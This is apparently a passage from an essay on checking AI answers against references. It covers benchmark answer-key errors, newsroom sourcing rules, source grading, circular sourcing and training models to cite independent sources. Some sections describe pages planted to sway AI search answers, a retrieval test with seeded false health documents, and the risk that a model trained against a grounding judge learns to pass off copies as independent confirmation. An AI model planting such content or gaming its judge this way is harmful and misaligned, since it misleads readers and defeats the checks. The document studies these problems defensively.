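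The model is wrong about 100 claims. The reference is right about 96 of these and wrong about the remaining 4. The model is right about the other 9,900 claims, but the reference is wrong about 396 of them. The two therefore disagree on at most 496 claims, and the reference is right about only 96 of those, or about one in five.

The sceptic's conclusion does hold for a gate that replaces the model's version with the reference's in every disagreement. Such a gate would correct 96 claims and spoil 396, leaving 9,600 correct, which is the reference's own accuracy. The result would be the same for any model, however good, because every claim would then match the reference.

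A filtering gate with the same reference would withhold the disputed claims. Of the roughly 9,500 that remained, at most 4 would be false, so precision would be above 99.9%. That is better than either the model or the reference alone, although the gate would also withhold 396 true claims.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the model had learned 50 of its 100 mistakes from the reference, a filtering gate would pass those 50, and precision would be about 99.5%, still better than 99%. Replacement would again leave 96% of the claims correct. But the reference would now be right in only 50 of the 400 disagreements, because it and the model would agree on the mistakes they shared.

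When a model disagrees with the reference, a weaker model is more likely to be the one that is wrong. If the model were right about 80% of the claims and the errors were independent, the reference would be right in more than four out of five disagreements, and replacing the model's answers with the reference's would raise accuracy from 80% to 96%. A replacement rule that made sense for an early chatbot could therefore make a later model's answers worse, even if the reference stayed the same.

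The relevant measure is accuracy on the kind of claim in question, not overall accuracy. A model may be more accurate than an encyclopedia on physics but still be unreliable about who belongs to a particular hall of fame. The organisation's own list would be a sound basis for replacing a model's answer about Yo-Yo Ma's induction. When it is unclear whether the model or the reference is more reliable, the gate can attribute the reference's version to its source instead of stating it as fact.

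### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of AI models show whether the model or the reference tends to be right when they disagree. A test's answer key is a reference, and a program that grades a model against it works much like a gate. Experts who later recheck the key can find out whether the key or the model was wrong.

Google's complaint about SimpleQA, the set of questions that Oumi used to test AI Overviews, had some basis. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google cleaned it up. After removing similar questions and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 left. They then compared the sources for each answer and removed another 145 questions, about 12%, that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They kept some questions after correcting the answers, but they don't say how many answers were simply wrong.

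Even so, the key was much more accurate than the model tested. Removing those 145 questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered from memory, from 54.0 to only 56.5 out of 100, so most of its apparent errors were probably real. That model is now old, but the result makes sense for obscure facts, such as how many games a basketball player appeared in one college season. A gate that replaced the model's answers with the key's would have corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

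The 12% probably overstates the problem in SimpleQA as a whole, because Haas and colleagues favored questions that three leading models all failed. A good model will usually appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this effect in image recognition. In ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that are difficult for AI models, human checks suggested that about 36% had wrong labels.

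The same effect helps explain the results of a recent physics audit. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck questions from six tests, focusing on those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The physicists attributed 194 of 308 problem cases to the test materials, 95 to the grading program and only 19 to the model.

The model was not necessarily right in all 194 cases, because some questions were ambiguous enough to have more than one defensible answer. One asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four. A gate that accepted only the key's answer would have rejected a reasonable alternative.

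The 95 grading errors are a separate problem because both the key and the model were right. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key gave $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. A better reference would not have prevented this error.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model's answers leading experts to correct the reference. Experts supplied 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but consulting the experts revealed subtle errors in their solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score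 was 49 out of 50.

A replacing gate that used the original solutions as its reference would have overwritten several of Astra's correct answers with wrong ones and corrected at most one wrong answer. The same solutions would have been much more useful for checking GLM 5.3, a weaker model that solved only 21 of the problems. Because it failed 29, the gate would have had many more chances to correct a mistake than to introduce one.

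Agreement among models can help show whether an AI answer or the reference is wrong. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 test questions. On a sound question, stronger models usually agree with the answer key more often than weaker ones do. Land and Bikel suspected the key was wrong when stronger models agreed with it less often. Excluding questions with no single best answer, the key was wrong in 95% of their 200 most suspicious cases.

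That result is partly circular. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. If strong models shared a misconception, a correct key could look wrong in both the search and the check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a test of word meanings, in which models pick out labels for review and people make the final decision.

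If reviewers examine only the questions on which a model and the answer key disagree, they will miss any mistake the two share. Ansari and colleagues could have found such mistakes on only two of their six tests, where the physicists examined every question in the audit, including those the model had seemed to get right.

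## Which sources are enough on their own

If an AI model and its reference share a mistake, only a second source can reveal it. But requiring a second source for every claim would be slow and block true claims that only one outlet has reported. News organisations face the same trade-off, and their written rules specify when one source is enough.

### The two-source rule and its exceptions

The BBC's news website generally aimed to have two independent sources before running a story, meaning roughly that neither got the story from the other. This rule appears in *Breaking News*, a page of BBC guidance dated July 16, 2009. The page is in the files of the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the conduct of the British press.

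Editors could make exceptions. One BBC correspondent was enough, because correspondents check their facts before filing. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, was also enough when it reported a Pentagon statement from Washington. The UK desk sometimes ran a story from the Press Association, a British agency, but was cautious about details such as a death toll until BBC staff had confirmed them. If a story relied on a single source other than a BBC correspondent, it had to identify that source. The BBC left hard cases to people who knew the source, such as its Africa editor, who might know and trust a particular agency correspondent in Senegal.

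*Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an undated BBC handbook chapter probably written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, calls two independent sources "the basic rule". It advises staff not to run a Press Association story that seems to come from a local newspaper unless they can confirm the facts or get more quotes, because publication by the BBC would make the story more credible. A reference gate also makes a claim more credible to readers who know the claim has passed it.

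More recent rules are similar. In *Section 3* of its 2025 editorial guidelines, the BBC tells staff to be "reluctant to rely on a single source". PBS, the American public broadcaster, generally wants producers to have at least two authoritative, independent, on-the-record sources before they include breaking news or controversial assertions.

The rules are stricter for anonymous sources, whose reputations don't suffer if they are wrong. In its April 2008 handbook, Reuters told reporters that a story should normally have two or three such sources. Using only one required a supervisor's approval. That source had to be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative, and the supervisor had to consider the track records of the source and the reporter. In a later, undated edition, *Standards & Values*, Reuters still limits stories with a single anonymous source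 to exceptional cases.

*The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) sets three conditions for using anonymous material. The material must be information, not opinion, and vital to the story. AP must have no other way to get it. The source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. AP also requires more than one source, except in rare cases when an authoritative figure gives information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". AP already had this exception in December 2008.

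That exception would be dangerous in a reference gate. A person who knows the small details of a meeting was probably there or spoke to someone who was, but a language model can invent details as easily as it can leave them out. The Teixeira draft, for example, gave a citizenship date that was exact to the day but wrong.

Newsrooms also make someone answerable for each exception. At AP, a manager must know who the anonymous source is. At NPR, the American public radio network, only certain senior editors can approve the use of one, according to *Who said that?* (2025). A gate that runs in seconds has no such person, so its designers must decide in advance which sources are enough for which claims.

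### What a source is in a position to know

The BBC's exception for AP was narrow. It trusted AP's reporters in Washington to report a Pentagon statement accurately, which didn't require trusting the Pentagon. It might accept a Press Association report that an accident had happened but not the death toll, because early counts can be too high. Reuters described a foreign minister as an authoritative source on foreign policy "but not necessarily on finance".

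These editors trusted a source only for the kinds of claims it was in a position to know. Wikipedia's editors have adopted the same principle in their reliable sources guideline, which tells them to judge whether a source is reliable for the statement in question. But a source can know the truth and still mislead, so Reuters told reporters to weigh an unnamed source's motive and track record as well as its position.

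Suppose a health ministry uses a press release to announce a new chief medical officer, state that hospital waiting times have fallen by a fifth, and warn that an opposition plan would close ten hospitals.

| Claim | Is the release enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry says waiting times have fallen | Yes | The release is the ministry's statement |
| The ministry has appointed a new chief medical officer | Usually | The ministry makes the appointment and would gain little by lying about it |
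| Waiting times have fallen by a fifth | No | The ministry has the figures, but also a reason to choose flattering ones |
| The opposition's plan would close ten hospitals | No | The ministry didn't write the plan and wants voters to dislike it |

All four answers assume the release is genuine. Reuters told reporters who doubted a caller's identity to ring back through the organisation's switchboard. A gate can at least check that the release appears on the ministry's website.

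AP (2022) does not allow its staff to publish a news release in its original form. They must judge the release's credibility, add information from other sources and credit the release for any material they use from it.

When a gate splits an answer into claims, it can turn a report of what someone said into a claim of fact. Suppose a draft reads "The ministry says waiting times have fallen by a fifth" and the gate drops the first three words. The remaining claim is that hospital waiting times have fallen. The ministry's release states this too, so a judge model would mark it as supported. The gate should keep the attribution unless it has better evidence for the claim, such as the hospitals' own records.

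Newsrooms often attribute a claim when they can't confirm it. John Daniszewski, who oversaw standards at AP, explained in a post apparently from 2017 that the agency attributes any disputable fact its staff did not witness, gather or confirm. The BBC warned its journalists that "reportedly" is not enough, presumably because it doesn't tell readers who made the report.

Attribution also lets an editor use two sources when neither is enough alone. In *News Online Guidance*, from the 2000s, the BBC told staff to avoid news agencies' estimates of crowds at controversial events and to give figures from both the police and the organisers where possible. Its example was a rally in Trafalgar Square attended by about 7,000 people according to the police and 15,000 according to the organisers. Seeing both figures shows readers how uncertain the count is and who might want it to be higher.

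The same principle applies to companies. A manufacturer's specification is a good source for a laptop's weight but a poor one for whether it is the best laptop to buy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose recording four things about each source behind an AI answer:

- whether it has a relevant tie to the subject of the question
- whether the answer adopts its claim
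- whether the tie affects how a reader should interpret the claim
- whether the answer discloses the tie

If any of the four is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so not knowing who owns a website never counts as evidence that the site is independent. This standard is strict, leaving 65 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown unresolved. Zhou and colleagues tested their software only on invented records with the answers already filled in. Finding those answers for real web pages would be much harder.

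### Grading sources for a machine

A gate can't ask the BBC's Africa editor about a correspondent in Senegal, so it needs a written list of source grades. Editors of the English Wikipedia keep such a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, for outlets they have repeatedly argued about. Its grades include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last of which rules out almost all use. The list doesn't cover every source, and absence from it doesn't count against an outlet.

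Many of the grades apply only to certain topics or periods. In a June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *The Washington Times* is marginal for politics and science, but most editors considered it generally reliable on other topics. The technology site ZDNet is generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, and generally unreliable afterwards. Editors criticised Red Ventures for publishing AI-written content without making this clear.

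Xinhua, China's state news agency, has no single grade. Editors agreed that it is generally reliable for facts, except where the Chinese government may have a reason to use it for propaganda. They also considered it reliable for the government's own views. A developer who copied only the list's status column would get "no consensus" for Xinhua and lose this guidance.

Other raters do give Xinhua an overall grade. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Xinhua English* rates it "questionable", with low credibility, because of poor sourcing and one-sided propaganda. In its undated handbook chapter, the BBC named Xinhua among official agencies with "quite a high credibility rating" and suggested that reporters explain when a source normally reflects the official view.

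The two grades may reflect little disagreement about the facts. Xinhua could publish propaganda and still accurately report the government's decisions. A gate that relied on the lower grade might reject Xinhua's report of a new Chinese tariff, and one that relied on the higher grade might accept its account of a protest in Beijing. Wikipedia's entry would help a gate handle both reports correctly.

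Wikipedia's editors also rate Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable, because anyone can edit it. The rating governs what editors may cite and doesn't measure how often Wikipedia is wrong. Even so, FActScore's reference is Wikipedia, which its own editors don't accept as a source.

Developers can also turn grades into numbers. Search systems that feed documents to an AI model often rank them by how closely their meaning matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this similarity by a weight for the type of source:

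$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is a document and $s_d$ is its source type. The researchers set the weights $\lambda$ by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text. A government page with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.45, while an AI-written post with a similarity of 0.8 would score only 0.24.

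They tried this on 120 health documents, including ten they had planted that closely matched the topics of the test questions but contained false or misleading medical claims. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and returned the top five.

The weights raised the share of returned documents that were relevant from 48% to 72%, but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was false. The weights had much less effect on the planted documents, which filled 16 of the 50 places without the weights and 14 with them. The number of planted documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. With only ten questions, the small overall drop could be due to chance.

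Planted documents probably survived because the system always returned five results. If the 15 candidates included only three good documents on a topic, a false one could still take fourth place despite its low weight. A gate could exclude sources below a minimum grade, even if that left fewer than five results, and treat the claim as not settled if too little evidence remained.

The weights also don't depend on the kind of claim. A health ministry's press release would get 0.90 both as a source on whom the ministry has appointed and as a source on whether waiting times have fallen.

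### Do fixed lists favour established outlets?

A list of trusted sources can favour outlets that are already well known and pass on their slant. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, a new local news site that the system didn't recognise would get less than half the weight of an established newspaper, however accurate the site was.

Lists also reflect their writers' views. When editors of the English Wikipedia banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* suggested that they cared more about the *Mail*'s opinions than its accuracy. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while the English edition has deprecated some state outlets from Iran, China and Russia.

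Well-regarded outlets can also make serious mistakes. The Ethical Journalism Network recalls that *The New York Times* and other major American media were criticized for relying too heavily on anonymous government sources before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Times* reporter Judith Miller wrote stories about Iraq in 2001 and 2002 based on false information from unnamed sources. Officials in Washington could know what their government believed without being reliable sources on which weapons Iraq had. A check that accepted *Times* stories because of the paper's reputation would probably have passed Miller's.

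Search without grades is also biased, because it tends to favor whoever publishes the most pages or the pages that best match the question. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test, the planted documents made up 8% of the collection but 32% of the results before weighting. A large company or a government can publish far more than a small newspaper, so dropping grades might not help new outlets.

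Grading is the better choice for a gate, as long as the grades can change. In 2025, Wikipedia's editors rated *The Washington Free Beacon*, an American political news site, generally unreliable before 2019, when it had a new editor, and generally reliable from then on. They recognised the improvement about six years late. Developers could respond faster if they graded outlets on samples of checked claims instead of reputation. They would still need to look beyond highly rated outlets that share a point of view. Reuters told reporters covering a dispute to seek at least one source from each side.

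### Pages planted to influence AI answers

Some people publish web pages mainly so that AI systems will repeat them. Germain created his hot-dog championship to show this was possible, but a company could do the same to promote a product, or a government to spread a false story.

Planted material can also reach a gate through a reference that the gate's designers trust. In 2022, the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation, reported that five language editions of Wikipedia, including Arabic and Spanish, cited pro-Russian disinformation sites that the English edition had blacklisted. A gate that treats all editions alike could therefore accept a claim from the Spanish edition even though the English edition blocks the claim's source.

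The risk is probably greatest for obscure subjects. No other page described Germain's contest, so nothing competed with his post. The health experiment didn't measure how often AI answers repeat planted claims. No model wrote answers from the documents, and a good one might have rejected some of the planted claims. The false documents also made up a larger share of the collection than they would in most web searches.

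Grading sources protects against planted pages only if the system correctly identifies who published them. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon labeled planted documents as more reliable types of source, the weights were worse at keeping them out. A gate should therefore identify the publisher from something hard to fake, such as the site's web address, rather than from the page's description of itself.

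Even when the publisher is known, a rule can limit which claims a page may support. Wikipedia's editors generally accept a personal blog only if its author is an expert on the subject, or for the author's uncontroversial statements about themselves. Under this rule, Germain's blog could support the claim that he is a journalist, but not that he won a hot-dog-eating championship. The editors also treat the British directory *Who's Who* as self-published, because the people listed in it supply most of the content.

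## When two sources count as one

If *Who's Who* and a politician's own website give the same date of birth, they count as one source, because the politician supplied the date to both. Newsrooms adopted the two-source rule to guard against a single person's mistake or lie, and the rule fails when the second source depends on the first.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone who tries to check a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. He compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. According to *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, the argument is that justification means appealing to something independent, and a mental picture that nobody can test can't confirm the memory it came from.

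### What makes two sources independent

Two sources are independent for a claim if their support for it comes from different evidence roots, such as separate interviews, observations or datasets. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into instructions for an AI judge. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root, as do several channels of one organisation or several searches of one dataset. A page that only reports what "multiple outlets" have published has no root of its own.

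Suppose a factory burns down and ten newspapers quote the fire service's statement that three people died. Their reports count as one source because they all rely on that statement. Two witnesses interviewed by different reporters count as two sources, even if both reporters work for the same newspaper.

An article can also have different roots for different claims. One of the ten papers may have sent a photographer who watched the factory burn. Its article is then independent evidence of the fire but not of the number of deaths, so a gate has to trace each claim's root separately.

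The judge in the study looks for signs of copying such as near-identical wording, the same specific figures, or a phrase like "according to AP". Matching figures are ambiguous because two reporters who each counted correctly would also agree. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt surname, is better evidence that one article came from the other.

### What a second source is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Hearing the source assert it multiplies the odds that it is true by the ratio of those two numbers:

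$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{4}{1}$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/5, or 80%. A second source with the same track record but separate underlying evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (about 94%).

A source that simply copies the first would assert the claim whether it was true or false. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many copies there are.

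Often nobody knows whether the second source copied. If it did so with probability $c$, and otherwise worked independently, it multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c + (1-c) \times 0.8}{c + (1-c) \times 0.2}$$

With a one-in-two chance of copying, the likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%.

| Chance that the second source copied | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
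|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 81% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

More sources help if each decides separately whether to copy. Four sources that each had a one-in-two chance of copying the first would together multiply the odds that the claim is true by $1.5^4$, or about 5, slightly more than one independent source would.

News outlets rarely decide separately, though. If one paper took a story from a news agency, the others probably did too. Suppose ten more sources all assert the claim, and it is equally likely that all ten copied the first or that none did. Ten independent sources of this quality would all assert a true claim only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so if all ten agree, they probably copied. The probability that the claim is true rises from 80% to only 82%.

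A reprint is stronger evidence when the editor checks the story first, because the editor's phone calls are a separate source. If an editor reprints every true story but drops half of the false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that the story is true from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%.

### Four confirmations of a false story

On October 25, 1972, *The Washington Post* reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of President Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. "Bob" Haldeman, was one of the people who controlled a secret campaign fund. The reporters, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, believed they had four confirmations, but Sloan had not told the grand jury this.

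In *All the President's Men*, Woodward and Bernstein (1974) trace how each confirmation failed. They had talked to Sloan but had never asked him exactly what the grand jury had asked or what he had answered. The jurors hadn't asked him about Haldeman at all.

The second source was an FBI agent, whom Bernstein questioned only briefly. Perry's *Watergate Case Study* describes a warning sign that the reporters noticed at the time. When asked whether he was sure it was Haldeman, the agent replied, "Yeah, John Haldeman." John was the first name of Nixon's other top aide, John Ehrlichman. When Bernstein called back, the agent said he could never remember first names.

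The third was Woodward's secret source, Deep Throat. Woodward accepted a coded confirmation from him instead of insisting on a clear statement.

The managing editor, Howard Simons, wanted a fourth source, with less than 20 minutes to the deadline. Bernstein phoned a lawyer at the Justice Department, who refused to comment. Bernstein then said he would count to ten, and asked the lawyer to hang up if there was any reason to hold the story and stay on the line if it was sound. The lawyer stayed on the line, and the *Post* counted this as a confirmation when he had meant it as a denial. The reporters later learned that he had understood the instructions backwards. Perry reports a different account from Barry Sussman, the city editor, who said the lawyer told him that Bernstein had mixed up the signals.

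These were four different people, so the story might have passed a check that only counted evidence roots, but none of them had clearly supported the claim that the *Post* printed. Bernstein had also told the lawyer that the paper already had three sources and knew what Sloan had told the grand jury. Even if the lawyer had understood the signal, his silence might simply have meant that he believed Bernstein.

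Haldeman did control the fund, as Deep Throat told Woodward after the story collapsed. Bradlee, the paper's executive editor, later recalled that Sloan could truthfully deny the story because he was asked about his testimony, not about the fund. Evidence that Haldeman controlled the fund made it seem plausible that Sloan had told the grand jury so, but it could not show that he had. A gate would need to treat these as two claims and count only the sources that support each one.

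### Officials who relied on the same exiles

In the Haldeman story, separate people seemed to support a claim but didn't. In much of the American coverage of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, the sources did support the claims, but often because they had heard those claims from the same few people.

*The Times and Iraq* (2004), a note from the New York Times' editors, reviewed hundreds of the paper's articles. Many of the faulty ones relied at least partly on Iraqi defectors and exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein removed. American officials had "eagerly confirmed" the exiles' accounts, and some of those officials later admitted that exiles had misled them too. A reporter who checked a defector's story with such an official would have gained a second, more authoritative source but no new evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Times' latest misstep is also greatest* called the word "circular"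 inadequate for this arrangement.

One of the defectors, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, claimed in a front-page article in December 2001 that Iraq had secret weapons facilities in underground wells, in private villas and under a Baghdad hospital. In 2004, American officials took him back to Iraq to point out the sites but found no sign of weapons programmes there.

Counting news reports can overstate the number of sources behind them. WNYC Studios' *Chalabi in charge* describes a letter that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group with American funding, sent to a Senate committee in June 2002. It listed 108 news reports that had used information from the group's defectors, but there were only six defectors.

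Even six overstates the number of independent sources. Six independent sources like those in the arithmetic above would turn even odds into more than 4,000 to 1. But these six came through one organisation with a strong interest in the invasion, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. Massing's *Now they tell us* cites a Defense Intelligence Agency study that found that most of the information from defectors linked to the exile leader Ahmad Chalabi had little or no value. Several of the defectors had invented or exaggerated their first-hand knowledge.

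According to No Left Turns' *Pre-war intelligence and the defectors* (2004), the American newspaper group Knight Ridder reported that specialists at the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department had disputed many of the defectors' allegations. Repetition also misled people inside the government. The White House (2005) quoted a commission's finding that intelligence briefings for senior officials had left "an impression of many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources.

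Esther Enkin, then executive editor of CBC News in Canada, uses the *Times*'s coverage as a warning against relying on a single source. An editor counting names at the time would have seen several sources. To find out that the officials' claims came from the same source, the editor would have had to ask each of them the question from the Online News Association's guide: "How do you know?"

Counting sources by their origin would not have prevented every error. The *Times*'s September 2002 story about aluminium tubes, which the government presented as parts for making nuclear fuel, relied on American intelligence rather than defectors. Its main fault was that it left hints of doubt about the tubes until 1,700 words into a 3,600-word article.

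### Agency copy and press releases

Ordinary news reports also routinely share an origin. In 2008, Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University published a study of 2,207 articles from five British national newspapers. About 60% consisted wholly or mainly of material from news agencies or public relations. The researchers found some such material in all but 12%.

An article built on agency copy can be accurate. If five newspapers describe a trial, the agency's reporter may have sat through all of it and be a better source than any of them. But a gate that found the same detail in all five would be relying on one reporter's account, or on one company's if the story began as a press release. The articles date from 2006, so the percentages may not fit newsrooms today. Still, based on those percentages, a one-in-two chance of copying doesn't seem too pessimistic an assumption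 for two newspaper reports of the same event.

Agency copy is also hard to recognise because newspapers often print it under their own reporters' names. A gate can detect long runs of identical text, but a reporter who rewrites the agency's sentences removes that clue without adding any evidence. Enkin describes the online version of the problem, in which a reporter's two sources are "two other blogs asserting something".

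### Claims that become their own evidence

A copied claim can even return to its original source and serve as evidence there. In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up as a joke. Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. By then, *The Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a University of Chicago Press book had all used the name, and Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 piece in *The Telegraph* to support it.

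The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined "citogenesis" for the process in which a writer repeats an unsourced statement from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the writer's article as its source. The statement now looks better supported than when it was new. A rule requiring two reputable publishers would have accepted the name "Brazilian aardvark", even though every use of it led back to one student. A nickname becomes slightly true once enough people use it, but repetition can't make a false date true.

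Dates can reveal circular sourcing. If Wikipedia's statement is older than the article it cites, and no one can find the claim anywhere earlier, the article probably took it from Wikipedia. A check needs the page's edit history to catch this, because the current version doesn't show when the claim was added.

AI-written text can start the same process without anyone intending it. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list, and King Features, a syndication company, had supplied it to both papers. The list attributed one of the invented books, *Tidewater Dreams*, to the novelist Isabel Allende.

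Suppose a chatbot had then recommended *Tidewater Dreams* and a gate had searched for the title. It could have found the book in two established newspapers from different cities. But both reports came from one list, which a language model had generated without any evidence that the book existed. If the chatbot ran on the same model or a similar one, its answer and the reference would have shared an error that came from the model.

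Wikipedia is exposed to this too. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated in 2024 that AI had written a substantial part of at least 5% of the English articles created that August. The estimate is now old, relies on fallible detection software, and doesn't show how many of the articles contained errors.

A gate can't reliably recognise artificial pages by their appearance. Zhao, Hao and colleagues created test cases by inserting synthetic documents into real search results. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and tidy text identified 90.5% of the synthetic documents with no false alarms. After the researchers matched each document's formatting to the pages around it, the same rule found none. A better detector might still have found some, but people who want a page to pass as genuine can make the same adjustments.

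### How often search answers rest on one root

Zhao, Hao and colleagues at Tencent, Peking University and Renmin University tested how well Yuanbao, Tencent's AI search assistant, used the pages it had retrieved for each of 256 answers. All 256 had already passed Tencent's check that the final answer was correct.

In one example, four responses correctly answer a question with the year 1945. The first cites two independent sources, while the second cites three pages that trace back to the same original source. The third ignores a retrieved page that disagrees, and the fourth cites the disagreeing page as support. An ordinary accuracy test would give all four full marks.

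The test has six layers, and checking stops at the first one an answer fails. The answer's label is the number of that layer, or 7 if it passes every layer that applies.

| Layer | An answer fails if | Answers that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | its main claim cites no existing, relevant page | 23 |
| 2. Number of sources | only one cited page supports the claim | 4 |
| 3. Independence | all the supporting pages share one evidence root | 85 |
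| 4. Conflict | it ignores a disagreement among the pages | 32 |
| 5. Wording | it distorts what the pages agree on, or doesn't say which source takes which side | 25 |
| 6. Weighing | it prefers weaker or outdated evidence | 2 |
| Passed | | 85 |

In 33.2% of the answers, the several pages cited all traced back to one original source. By coincidence, the same number of answers passed the whole test. Only 229 answers reached the third layer, and 37% of those had a single original source. Under a gate that counted supporting pages, all 229 would have counted as corroborated.

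The result comes from one service and mainly Chinese pages, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. The 85 answers were also not necessarily bad, because the test requires two roots for every main claim, and some claims, such as whom a ministry has appointed, need only one good source.

An AI judge also has to infer the roots from the pages' text. It can group two articles that both credit Reuters, but it may miss that two articles rewrote the same press release if neither mentions it. So the true share of answers with one root could be higher than 33.2%.

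### Training a model to use independent sources

Zhao, Hao and colleagues then used the test to train a model. They first taught a small judge model, built on Qwen3-4B, to apply the six layers. Its agreement with the correct labels on 1,160 constructed cases rose from 38% to 84%. The judge then scored answers by another model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to write higher-scoring answers. The retrieved pages stayed fixed, so Qwen3-8B could improve only by using them differently.

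On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of answers that got past the first four layers rose from 19% to 40%.

Much of the gain came from learning to cite anything at all. The number of answers that failed the first layer fell from 186 to 20. The number that failed for having a single root rose from 123 to 172, because many more answers reached the third layer. Among the answers that reached it, the share with one root fell from 43% to 35%. Independence did improve, but by much less than the average label suggests.

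Some failures were unavoidable, because no honest answer can score above 3 when every retrieved page that supports a claim traces back to the same original source. A higher score would mean that the judge had made a mistake or the model had learned to present copies as independent confirmation. The researchers describe a check for such cases but report no result from it.

The test measures grounding (how well the retrieved pages support an answer), not whether the answer is true. Training did not reward correctness, and the researchers don't claim it made the answers more accurate. They recommend using the test alongside an accuracy check.

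### Grading the whole chain

Counting a claim's original sources doesn't show what happened to the claim on its way to the reader. In April 2003, the *Times* reported that an Iraqi scientist had told an American military team that Iraq destroyed chemical weapons just before the war. The reporter heard this from members of the team. The scientist could have lied, the team could have misunderstood him, or the paper could have overstated what the team said.

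*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a method for such chains from Islamic scholarship. After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, people passed on reports of his words and deeds, known as hadith, through long chains of narrators. Scholars required each report to come with its full chain of names, and they graded every narrator for honesty and accuracy. They rated a chain by its weakest narrator and counted a chain with a gap as weak. They also judged the content separately, since a reliable chain could carry a faulty text.

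In Raja's version, the narrators are the original source, the software that extracts its text, and the AI models that summarise it or use it to answer questions. Each narrator gets a grade for each subject, because a model may be precise about historical dates and unreliable about physics. If a poor extraction tool loses information, a strong model later in the chain can't restore it.

A chain of narrators is at most as reliable as its least reliable narrator. If three narrators each pass on a claim correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three pass it on correctly only 73% of the time. Raja's software gives a chain the lowest grade among its narrators and doesn't account for this build-up of errors, so it can overrate long chains.

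A second chain can raise a claim's grade if it shares no narrator with the first and at least one of the chains is reasonably good. Several weak chains are not enough. Hadith scholars also watched for a pivot narrator, through whom several apparently separate chains passed. In the Iraq coverage, the exiles were the pivot between the defectors' stories and the officials who confirmed them. Raja's software checks for a shared narrator, a shared original source, or AI models from the same family, which may have learned the same mistakes.

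Raja tested the grading on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, some with deliberately added errors. The software blocked all 4,057 test claims whose chain included a narrator it had rejected. But it had too few examples to grade the least reliable narrator, which corrupted 18% of the claims it handled. In the main comparison, the software showed at most 4.8% of the claims. None of those contained an added error, but software that withholds more than 95% of the claims it checks would be of little use to readers. Raja attributes the withholding to the part that checks content, which could not reach a verdict on most ordinary prose.

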